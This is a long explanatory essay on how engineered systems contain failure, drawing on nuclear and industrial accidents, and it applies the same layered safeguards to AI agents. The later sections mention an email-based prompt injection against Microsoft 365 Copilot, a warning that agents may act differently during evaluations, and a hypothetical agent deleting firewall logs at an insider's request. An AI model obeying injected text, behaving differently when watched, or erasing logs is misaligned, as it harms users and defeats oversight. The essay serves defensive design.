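# Defence in depth, circuit breakers, graceful degradation and audit trails: how complex systems contain failure, and how the same patterns apply to AI

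## How complex systems fail, and what the four patterns do

Engineers use defence in depth, circuit breakers, graceful degradation and audit trails to keep a failure in one part of a system from turning into a disaster. Operators of nuclear plants, aircraft, stock exchanges and large computer services rely on some mix of these four patterns, and developers of AI systems have begun to borrow them. Most engineering effort goes into making parts that do not break, but engineers use these patterns to plan for what happens when a part breaks anyway.

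| Pattern | What the designer has to answer | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | What stands between a fault and harm? | Successive levels of protection, each meant to stop an accident if the levels before it have failed |
| Circuit breaker | What stops the fault from spreading? | A device or rule that interrupts a process when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and that someone can reset |
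| Graceful degradation | What keeps running? | A planned loss of less important functions so that the essential ones continue |
| Audit trail | How does anyone find out what happened? | A time-ordered record, protected against alteration, from which others can reconstruct who or what did which action |

The four patterns do little to prevent the first fault. Better parts, testing and training make it less likely, and a designer who skimps on them because the patterns look strong has misunderstood what the patterns are for.

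### Faults, failures and a cold house

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and a home boiler can illustrate all three. A *fault* is a defect in a part, such as a cracked ignition electrode, and it may make no difference for weeks. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call such a fault dormant, and active once it causes an *error*, meaning a wrong state somewhere inside the system. An error doesn't always lead to a failure. If the flame doesn't catch at first but the boiler lights on its second attempt, nobody in the house notices. A *failure* occurs when the system stops doing what it should, as when the boiler doesn't light at all and the house gets no heat.

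In this scheme every component is itself a system, so the boiler's failure is also a fault in the house. The right word depends on where one draws the boundary. A service can also fail while meeting its written specification, if the specification leaves out something the users need.

The plumber never insulated the water pipe above the bedrooms. The bare pipe does no harm while the house is warm, so nobody has thought about it in years. It is a *latent condition*, a weakness that goes unnoticed until another event makes it matter. The holes in the Swiss cheese model of accidents represent weaknesses of this kind.

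With the boiler out, the family runs electric heaters in the living room. The heaters overload the circuit and the breaker trips, which prevents a wiring fire but also cuts off the heating. The living-room thermometer still reads 18 degrees, which misleads the family into going to bed, and the pipe in the loft freezes and splits. This is a *cascade*, a failure that spreads because each failing part overloads or misleads the next.

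The family could have turned the water off at the main and drained the pipes. The empty house could then stay cold for weeks without damage. This is a *safe state* for the plumbing, a condition a system can stay in without causing harm. Whether a safe state exists depends on what needs protecting. If a newborn baby lives in the house, draining the pipes solves very little, because the baby needs heat.

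### Why sound parts fail together

A careful owner could have foreseen the burst pipe, but the sociologist Charles Perrow was interested in accidents that nobody could have foreseen. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led him to the subject, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that two properties of a system together make some accidents unavoidable.

*Interactive complexity* is the tendency of parts to affect one another along paths that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* associates it with features such as closely spaced parts, components shared by several subsystems, feedback loops, and instruments that show the state of the plant only indirectly. Chemical plants often use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem late in the process can affect stages near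 the start. A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line has no such path to the other stages.

*Tight coupling* means that a process has little slack. It cannot wait, its steps have one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Staff in a loosely coupled system can often improvise a substitute, but those in a tightly coupled one must rely mostly on the buffers and substitutes that designers built in beforehand.

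A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, or the reverse. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it gives way, everyone understands what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can stand in and the dean can retract a bad decision the following week. Perrow classed nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note from the US government's health-care quality agency, similarly classes many health-care organisations as complex, but only hospitals as both.

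Perrow's case of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* is an example of an unplanned path. Going up the Mississippi near New Orleans, the ship grazed a submerged wreck. Some charts had the wreck in the wrong place, and the listed depth dated from a time when the river was higher. The wreck cut the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the warmth thinned it and made it flow faster, until it reached the packing around a shaft that ran through to the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, and a spark set it off. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Hours later, trained firefighters opened a door and met a series of explosions from three small "empty" gas cylinders, stored just inside, that had burst in the heat. They mistook the explosions for oil vapour and gave up on that part of the ship.

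An inspector who checked the tank, the pump room and the engine room separately would have had little reason to object to any of them. Tests usually check a part against its own specification, and no specification covered oil creeping along a shaft. Engineers can't test every combination of parts either. A system of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these may behave differently hot or cold, full or empty. As Perrow made clear, nearly all interactions are the ordinary planned kind, even in very complex systems, but nobody knows in advance where the few others are.

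According to Perrow, four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them, and three had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and Perrow came to argue that such devices cause accidents as well as prevent them. Together, the four failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted.

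"Normal" in Perrow's title means normal in the way death is, though each of us dies only once, and doesn't refer to frequency. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident narrowly, as one where everyone tries hard to be safe but an unexpected interaction of failures brings the system down anyway. This excludes Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Bhopal gas leak, because Perrow thought managers could have prevented them. The theory therefore covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests, and it is difficult to test because any accident involving a negligent manager is excluded. Proponents of a rival theory, High Reliability Theory, put their trust in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and found High Reliability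 Theory the weaker, according to Perrow.

The two properties are useful whichever side of that dispute is right. Perrow preferred to divide a system into modules so that a failure in one would not spread to the others, and he thought society should abandon dangerous systems that engineers could not divide this way. A circuit breaker is an easier way to get some of the same separation. It loosens the coupling at one chosen point, and only when something has gone wrong.

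### Robustness and resilience

Reliability, safety and robustness mean different things. Avižienis and colleagues define *reliability* as continuity of correct service and *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A boiler that shuts down at the slightest sign of trouble is safe but not very reliable. *Robustness* is the capacity to absorb a wide range of disturbances, though in practice mostly ones that someone anticipated.

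*Resilience* is the slippery one. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, sorted its technical uses into four senses, and the cold house can illustrate each:

- Rebound is the return to normal after a shock. The plumber comes and the heating is back by Thursday.
- Robustness, which some authors simply call resilience, would be proper insulation on the pipe.
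- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past what it was ready for. The neighbours take the baby in and somebody finds a camping stove.
- Sustained adaptability belongs to the architecture of a system and shows over years. The owners can refit the house for a different source of heat when gas becomes too expensive.

Improving one of these can weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but more expensive and harder to restore after they fall.

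Woods focuses on graceful extensibility. He calls its opposite brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them believe. They fail less often than this would suggest because staff in various roles see trouble coming and compensate. He argues for monitoring saturation, which is how much of the capacity to respond is already in use. An intensive care unit with one free bed may be running well and still be close to saturation.

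This is the subject of resilience engineering, a school of safety research that took shape around the collection *Resilience Engineering Concepts and Precepts* (Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, 2006). The collection treats failure as a product of the adjustments people have to make to cope with a complicated world. Because time and resources are limited, those adjustments are always approximate, and the same habit of adjusting that usually keeps things going sometimes goes wrong. Researchers in this tradition therefore study how people and organisations handle surprises more than how components break.

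The four patterns fit this picture badly because they prepare for failures that somebody foresaw. Somebody has to decide in advance where to set the circuit breaker's threshold, which functions to shed, and which events to log. This leads to the objection that the patterns make a system more robust but no more resilient. A short wiki note, *The Four Concepts Of Resilience*, explicitly classes graceful degradation as robustness, treating it only as a way to mitigate breakdowns.

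This is mostly right as a description of what the patterns contain, but people need time to adapt and something left to work with. Woods says one way a system breaks down is that disturbances cascade faster than its staff can respond, and a circuit breaker that halts the cascade gives them more time. He also says that in an emergency, skilled operators of digital services block potential cascades and decide which functions to preserve. Both are much easier if a designer has already built in the controls. The same organisations hold long, blame-free reviews afterwards, and they need a record of what happened to do so.

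At Three Mile Island, for example, the staff brought in two pumps that weren't designed to cool a core to keep coolant circulating. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days, until natural circulation could take over. Using these pumps wasn't part of any plan, but the containment had held, so there was time for an improvised fix to work.

The reply holds only if someone competent is there to use the time. A breaker that stops a process at three in the morning helps little if nobody on shift understands the process. Woods warns that managers under production pressure tend to overlook the adapting that goes on around them and cut the resources that make it possible. Automatic protections that look strong could plausibly encourage this. Woods's evidence is case studies from hospitals, the military and computer operations, which make the mechanism believable but don't measure how much time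 any pattern provides.

### When someone wants the system to fail

Accidents require bad luck, usually a lot of it. After the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. According to *Accidents, Normal*, none became a catastrophe because the other necessary conditions were missing. The wind has to blow toward people who live nearby and have had no warning.

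An attacker can look for the one case in which every protection fails and produce it on purpose, instead of waiting for those conditions to coincide. Suppose some unusual input defeats all of a system's checks and turns up once in a million ordinary uses. A designer thinking about accidents may reasonably call that remote, but someone who submits a million random inputs by machine has about a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, and can then repeat it at will. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a very poor guide to how the system will withstand attack.

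Avižienis and colleagues cover both kinds of trouble in one scheme. They define a *vulnerability* as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm, and they count hackers, corrupt insiders and malicious software among their intruders. They also separate malice from intent. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, somebody had deliberately tied a fire door open, presumably for convenience, without meaning any harm. An adversary may also target the protections themselves. He may trip a breaker just to take a service down, and he has an obvious reason to alter the log.

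### Models, agents and high stakes

In AI, a *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A large language model takes in text and produces text. An *AI agent* is such a model connected to software through which it can act. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query, an email or a bank transfer. An *action gate* checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. *Human approval* means that the action waits until that person agrees. A firm might let an agent read invoices and propose payments, with a gate that allows small payments to known suppliers, blocks transfers to countries where the firm has no business, and sends everything else to an accountant.

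In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) place such gates at the point where the agent acts and tamper-evident logging at every stage of its work. They note that a minor error early in a run can cascade into actions with large effects. If the invoice agent misreads an account number and saves the wrong number to memory, every later step inherits the mistake, even if the step itself is carried out correctly.

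Agents also have a form of interactive complexity that is inherent to language models. A model receives its instructions and its data both as text, so a document that the agent was only supposed to read can direct its actions. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this *prompt injection*. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The model created a path from the inbox to confidential files that nobody had designed.

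How much protection such a system needs depends on where it runs. A setting is *high-stakes* when the possible harm is severe, there is little time to correct a mistake, and the people exposed did not choose the risk. All three conditions hold for a sedated patient whose infusion pump has the wrong dose, and for a household downstream of a failing dam. Only the first two hold for a mountaineer, who chose to climb, and none hold for a poor film recommendation. When other people carry the risk, an outsider has to be able to check the safeguards, because the operator may be confident in them but is not the one who gets hurt if they fail.

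## Defence in depth and the independence of its levels

Nuclear engineers have worked out defence in depth more fully than anyone else, partly because a reactor's neighbours carry a risk they did not choose and cannot easily check. The idea comes from the military, where a commander who expects the front line to give way prepares more lines behind it to slow the enemy at each one. The standard civilian account comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually cited as INSAG-10, divides a plant's protection into five levels.

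| Level | Aim | Main means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | Wide safety margins, proven materials, trained staff, preventive maintenance |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Automatic relief valves, alarms, periodic inspection |
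| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Emergency cooling after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Additional equipment, accident management | Filtered vents for the containment, cooling water from any available source |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response | Monitoring, sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

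Levels 3 and 4 are separated by the *design basis*, the set of accidents that designers assume and must show the plant can survive. It includes a broken coolant pipe. For the plants running in 1996, it did not include the complete loss of a safety system and all its backups, which designers had thought too improbable, so that accident falls under Level 4. Engineers make deliberately pessimistic assumptions up to Level 3, but at Level 4 they can use realistic estimates, and staff may use equipment for jobs it was never meant to do.

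The IAEA group put prevention first because engineers know how a plant behaves in normal running. Outside those conditions its equipment generally performs worse, and the later levels have to work in circumstances that nobody knows well. Those levels are still compulsory. A plant needs off-site emergency plans even if everyone expects the first four levels to be enough, and its owner can't use accident management to excuse a poor design. The group also wrote that having several protections does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing.

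### Levels, barriers and spares

The levels mostly exist to protect physical barriers. A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers between its radioactive material and the outside world: the solid fuel, the metal tube around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit, and the containment building. The barriers are always in place, while a level consists of the equipment, procedures and people that keep them intact or deal with the consequences if they break. The number of barriers is a poor measure of how deep the defence is, because one event may be able to break several of them.

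A spare part doesn't add a level either. Two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system provide *redundancy*, which makes Level 3 more reliable. *Diversity* means doing the same job in different ways. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrates both with a ship. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine, and a mixture of nuclear steam and diesel engines makes a total loss of power less likely still. The lifeboats would be another level, because they are for use when both the engines and the hull have failed.

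The NRC has not always distinguished layers of defence from redundant equipment. One of its definitions of defence in depth refers to successive compensatory measures and another to independent and redundant layers. Drouin and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear whether parallel sets of equipment within one system count as layers. Counting them as layers would overstate the system's depth of defence.

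The same history traces the idea to a March 1956 letter about reactor safety from the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to a member of Congress. The letter said that engineers should recognise the possible accidents, make them improbable, and protect the public through containment and isolation if one happened anyway. A year later, a government study of reactor accidents called for "multiple lines of defense". By 1967 the regulator had settled on three: quality in design, construction and operation, then systems to prevent accidents, then systems to limit the consequences. After a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, an NRC report said that more than one line is needed because people are fallible and equipment breaks, so no single line can be perfect.

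### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 defeated three levels within hours. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, it began at about four in the morning, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. This was a fairly ordinary Level 1 failure. The reactor shut down automatically, but a core goes on producing heat after shutdown as its radioactive material decays. Backup pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because the valves on both supply lines were closed. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operator missed the other.

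Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as intended at Level 2, but then stuck open. The instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators believed the circuit was sealed while cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. Emergency pumps began forcing in more water, as intended at Level 3. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation, so the operators relied on the gauge of a connected tank, the pressurizer. That gauge showed plenty of water, and they cut back the emergency flow to stop the tank from filling completely. They had also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. Much of the core lost its water and overheated.

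By the end, part of the fuel had melted, the metal tubes around it had failed, and the cooling circuit had been open as long as the valve was, but the containment building held. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. It puts the largest possible dose at the site boundary below 100 millirem.

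One can reasonably call this a success for defence in depth, since the last barrier worked, but the earlier levels did not fail independently. The stuck valve drained the circuit, and the misleading readings led trained people to turn down the system that would have kept the core cool, so the failure of Level 2 helped to cause the failure of Level 3. The IAEA group cites the accident as an example of how a mistaken action, as opposed to a forgotten step, can disable several protections at once. Drouin and colleagues report that an NRC task force had reached a similar view in 1979, concluding that undetected common failures limit how far anyone can rely on any level of prevention.

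### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, none of the three main protections against a gas leak was in service at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that staff had drained the coolant from the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank of methyl isocyanate cold, to use it in another part of the plant. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare had been out of action for three months. About a ton of water got into the tank, apparently through a faulty valve, and reacted violently with the contents.

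About 40 tons of the chemical escaped over some 90 minutes, according to the review *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*. Broughton gives an estimate of 3,800 immediate deaths, mostly in the slum next to the plant, and cites figures as high as 10,000 for the first few days.

The refrigeration unit, the scrubber and the flare had the same managers, although they were different machines that worked on different principles and would have looked independent on paper. The plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and head office wanted to sell it. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes cutbacks there in staffing, training and the upkeep of safeguards. Under the rule that the IAEA group later wrote for reactors, a plant in that condition should not have been running.

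Working safeguards might not have stopped the disaster. Engineers have doubted that the scrubber or the flare could have handled such a fast release, because both were designed for smaller ones. Refrigeration would probably have slowed the reaction, giving staff more time to respond and residents more time to wake up.

### The arithmetic of layers

Chemical companies and refineries quantify their layers of protection with a simple method called *layer of protection analysis*. The usual reference is a 2001 book of that name from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body. The analyst picks one accident, estimates how often the event that would start it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed.

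Suppose the controller that stops a tank from overfilling breaks down once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator who should respond to a high-level alarm fails one time in ten, as does an automatic shut-off valve. An overflow system that carries the liquid to a safe basin fails one time in a hundred. The rate of spills is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years. A company with 1,000 such tanks can expect a spill about once a century.

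The alarm and the shut-off valve then turn out to use the same level sensor. If it sticks, the alarm stays silent and the valve stays open. The analyst can therefore count the two as only one layer, and the calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one spill in 10,000 years. The company as a whole should now expect a spill every ten years, although neither device has become less reliable. If the controller also uses that sensor and the sensor fails, the same fault starts the accident and disables both protections. Only the overflow is left, so the figure rises to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the company should expect a spill somewhere every year.

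A layer also has to be in service to reduce risk. A flare that is out of action for three months of the year has an average failure probability of at least 0.25, however well it works in the other nine. During those three months its failure probability is 1, so multiplying by it does not lower the overall probability of an accident.

A less obvious reason to use several moderately reliable layers instead of one extremely reliable layer is that engineers can check them. A few hundred trials give a rough idea of whether a valve fails one time in a hundred, but checking that a single device fails no more than once in 100,000 demands takes several hundred thousand. The IAEA group argues that with several independent levels in a reactor, each part needs only moderate reliability, which ordinary experience can confirm. Some of the difficulty remains, because the whole calculation depends on the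 layers being independent, and testing whether two of them fail together only once in 10,000 demands would take tens of thousands of demands on the pair.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Counting two linked layers as one is crude, because most linked layers can still fail separately. Two identical pumps in one room usually fail at different times, but a flood, a bad batch of bearings or a technician who makes the same mistake twice can stop both. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The simplest way to estimate it is the *beta factor*, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. A channel is one of several parallel sets of equipment that do the same job, and beta is the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other channels.

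If two channels each fail with probability 0.01, and 10 per cent of those failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures, with probability 0.009 for each channel, are independent and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both channels fail together is therefore about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 for fully independent channels.

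| Identical channels | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, with 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The third channel is close to a waste of money, and adding more copies cannot bring the total below 0.001. The owner would do better to reduce the shared fraction. Moving one channel to another building or buying it from another manufacturer might halve beta to 5 per cent, which would lower the total for the original pair to about 0.0006.

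The model slightly understates the benefit of a third channel, because it assumes that a shared failure always disables every channel, when in practice one sometimes survives. A bigger problem is that beta is hard to measure, because shared failures of good equipment are rare and there is little data. The IAEA group counts common-cause effects, along with the reliability of software, among the things that probability calculations handle badly. It asks designers to limit common-cause effects directly, using physical separation against hazards such as fire, and diversity against mistakes in design, manufacture and maintenance. Fukushima is an example of too little separation, and Ariane 501 of too little diversity.

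### A flooded plant and an identical backup

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, whose main buildings stood roughly 10 metres above the sea. The plant had thirteen diesel generators and backup batteries. Most of the generators were in basements, and so were many of the batteries and the electrical panels that distributed the power. Water disabled nearly all of this equipment, and three reactor cores melted over the following days.

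The plant's generators even had some diversity. Three were cooled by air instead of seawater and stood above basement level, and they survived the wave. Two were still useless because the water had reached the panels they fed. The third supplied reactors 5 and 6, whose fuel was not damaged.

The same earthquake had caused both the emergency and the tsunami that disabled the response to it. Fifteen years earlier, the IAEA group had warned that flooding could both start an accident and prevent people from coping with it. The people who applied defence in depth at Fukushima had assumed a wave of about 6 metres, and the safety of almost every generator, panel and battery depended on that one estimate.

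The problem takes a new form with small modular reactors, several of which may stand on one site. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), a supplement to the 1996 report, finds the five levels still valid but calls for more independence between them. Neighbouring modules may share a control room or a pool, and an earthquake would shake them all. If a regulator has set its limits for the failure of a single module, the failure of two from one cause would do unacceptable harm outside the site.

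Separation would not have saved Ariane 501, the first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. The rocket carried two units for measuring its own motion, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. The software came from the older Ariane 4. One routine in it, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number had stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

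The board of inquiry found that the programme had concentrated on random hardware failures. An identical spare is a sensible remedy for these, because if a chip burns out in one unit, the chip in the other is probably fine. For a software flaw, the beta factor was effectively 1, because two copies of a program that receive nearly the same input will do nearly the same thing.

### Programs written apart

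An obvious remedy is to have a second team write the second program. Algirdas Avižienis was an early advocate of this approach, under the name *N-version programming*. Several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well if teams that work separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

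Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. They all received the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

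The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 130 shared failures. Some of the shared failures involved programs from different universities, so students discussing their work with each other can't be the whole explanation.

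Redundancy still helped. Calculations from the published counts show that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have been wrong about 37 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version. That 19-fold improvement might well be worth paying for, but a buyer who assumed independence would have expected more than 600-fold. The programmers were students working on a single problem, so the exact figures should not be applied to professional teams. However, the experiment was designed to test the assumption of independence, and it showed that the assumption was badly wrong in this case.

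Eckhardt and Lee had already supplied an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. They defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program, written to the specification, fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

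Probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true of a real problem.

Suppose 98 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while half of all programs fail on each of the other 2 per cent. A typical program then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would give the share of inputs on which both fail, 0.01 per cent. But they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5 per cent of all inputs and fifty times the predicted share. This happens even if the teams that wrote the programs never meet. An attacker who can recognise the hard inputs could submit only those and defeat both programs a quarter of the time.

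Keeping teams apart doesn't stop their programs from failing on the same inputs when those inputs are inherently hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 and showed that using different methods can reduce these shared failures. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together as rarely as independence predicts, or even more rarely. Making two teams use different methods therefore helps more than forbidding them to talk. The same reasoning applies to safeguards around AI models, where researchers have begun to measure how correlated the failures are instead of assuming they are independent.

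### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. He developed the underlying theory in *Human Error* (1990), and his short article *Human error: models and management* (2000) made the model famous in medicine. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese and each weakness is a hole. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers may have created years before. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model was useful in hospitals because it drew attention away from the nurse who made the last mistake and towards the people who had stocked two drugs in similar bottles.

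Critics complain that the picture shows static slices, each separate from its neighbours, so that an alignment of holes looks like bad luck. This is only partly fair to Reason, who wrote that the holes continually open, close and move. He said much less about why holes in different slices open at the same time, which is the main thing to explain in most of the accidents above. Adding another slice can help very little, as the table of identical channels shows, but a reader who has only seen the picture could easily conclude that it always solves the problem.

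In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen objected to defence in depth itself, because in a system with many defences the loss of one has no immediate, visible effect. For example, a plant might drain the coolant from a refrigeration unit to save money, with no apparent consequence. The next manager then takes over a plant that apparently runs well without refrigeration. Under steady pressure to cut costs, people in different departments make decisions that are each sensible locally, and nobody can see how little protection is left. Rasmussen attributed Bhopal and other accidents to this kind of drift rather than to a coincidence of independent failures. He argued that if one trigger had not set off the accident, another would have sooner or later.

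His argument differs from Perrow's complaint that safety devices can cause accidents. Even a device that works perfectly and adds no complexity would hide the failures of the other layers. In a system with five layers, four can fail before anyone outside the maintenance department notices, whereas if there were only one layer, its first failure would do harm and everyone would hear about it.

### Testing the layers

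Defence in depth hides failures, as Rasmussen argued, so organisations need to look for them. The IAEA group requires safety systems to be testable. It also asks plants to investigate minor incidents for signs of hidden weaknesses, especially those that could affect more than one level.

Frequent testing reduces the time a valve can be stuck without anyone knowing. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks about once in ten years and nothing shows that it has stuck. If a technician tests it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the valve is out of service about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. If nobody tests the valve for ten years, the chance that it has stuck by the end is 63 per cent. An analyst can therefore use the figure of 0.1 for the valve in the tank example only if someone will test the valve at least every two years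 or so.

A layer that shows its own failure at once is even better. The light for the relief valve at Three Mile Island showed whether the valve had an electrical signal holding it open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators thought the valve was closed. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown that it was still open.

Tests can weaken the defences they check. A test may take a layer out of service for a while, and a technician who closes a valve for the test can forget to reopen it. A technician who tests both channels on the same day, with the same wrong instructions, can disable both, so some plants stagger their tests.

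Testing each layer alone also misses shared causes of failure. The generators at Fukushima would have passed a start-up test on the morning of the tsunami, and they did start when the grid failed. Finding a shared cause requires checking directly which protections are in the same room, use the same power supply, run the same software or depend on the same estimate of how high the sea can rise. The Bhopal disaster is a reason to check for a shared maintenance budget too.

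A test also does little good if nobody has to act on the result. Under the IAEA group's rule against running with a protection missing, a manager with a production target doesn't get to decide whether to keep running, provided that somebody enforces the rule. The flare at Bhopal had been out of service for three months, and nobody needed a test to discover that. According to Broughton, the local government knew that the plant had safety problems but held back because it feared losing a large employer.

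## Layered safeguards around AI models and agents

The firm from the earlier example, whose AI agent reads invoices and proposes payments, could put seven layers of protection between a bad decision and lasting harm. All seven appear in some form in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with five cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

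| Layer | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Most plainly harmful requests | Inputs unlike anything in the training |
| Input and output filters | Known kinds of attack, leaks of recognisable data | New wordings, and harm that depends on context |
| Least privilege | Any action outside the agent's access | Misuse of access that the task really requires |
| Action gate | Actions that break a rule or look dangerous | Dangerous actions that look ordinary |
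| Human approval | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Errors the reviewer can't see or doesn't look for |
| Isolation from other systems | Spread of damage beyond a boundary | Damage inside the boundary, or through a connection left open |
| Limits on what can't be undone | Permanent loss of data or money | Harm that is immediate, such as a leaked secret |

Isolation and the limits on irreversible actions resemble the later levels of a reactor's defence, because they reduce the damage from an action that has already happened. The other five safeguards are meant to prevent the action. A second filter or a second method of safety training is more like a spare pump than a new level, because it backs up a safeguard that is already there.

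### Training, filters and permissions

Safety training is the only layer inside the model. Developers reward the model for acceptable answers and penalise harmful ones until it refuses most harmful requests. This protection stays with the model wherever it is deployed, but nobody can list the inputs on which it will fail. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, so tests can make this layer look more effective than it is.

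Filters check the text going into and out of the model. For the invoice agent, a filter could reject a document with hidden instructions or hold back a reply that contains another customer's bank details. The agencies expect input controls to only partly reduce the common risks.

*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the access its task needs. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change files anywhere on a company's computers. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the update and deletes the logs. If the agent had access only to the folders that updates need, it could not have deleted the logs, however innocent the request sounded.

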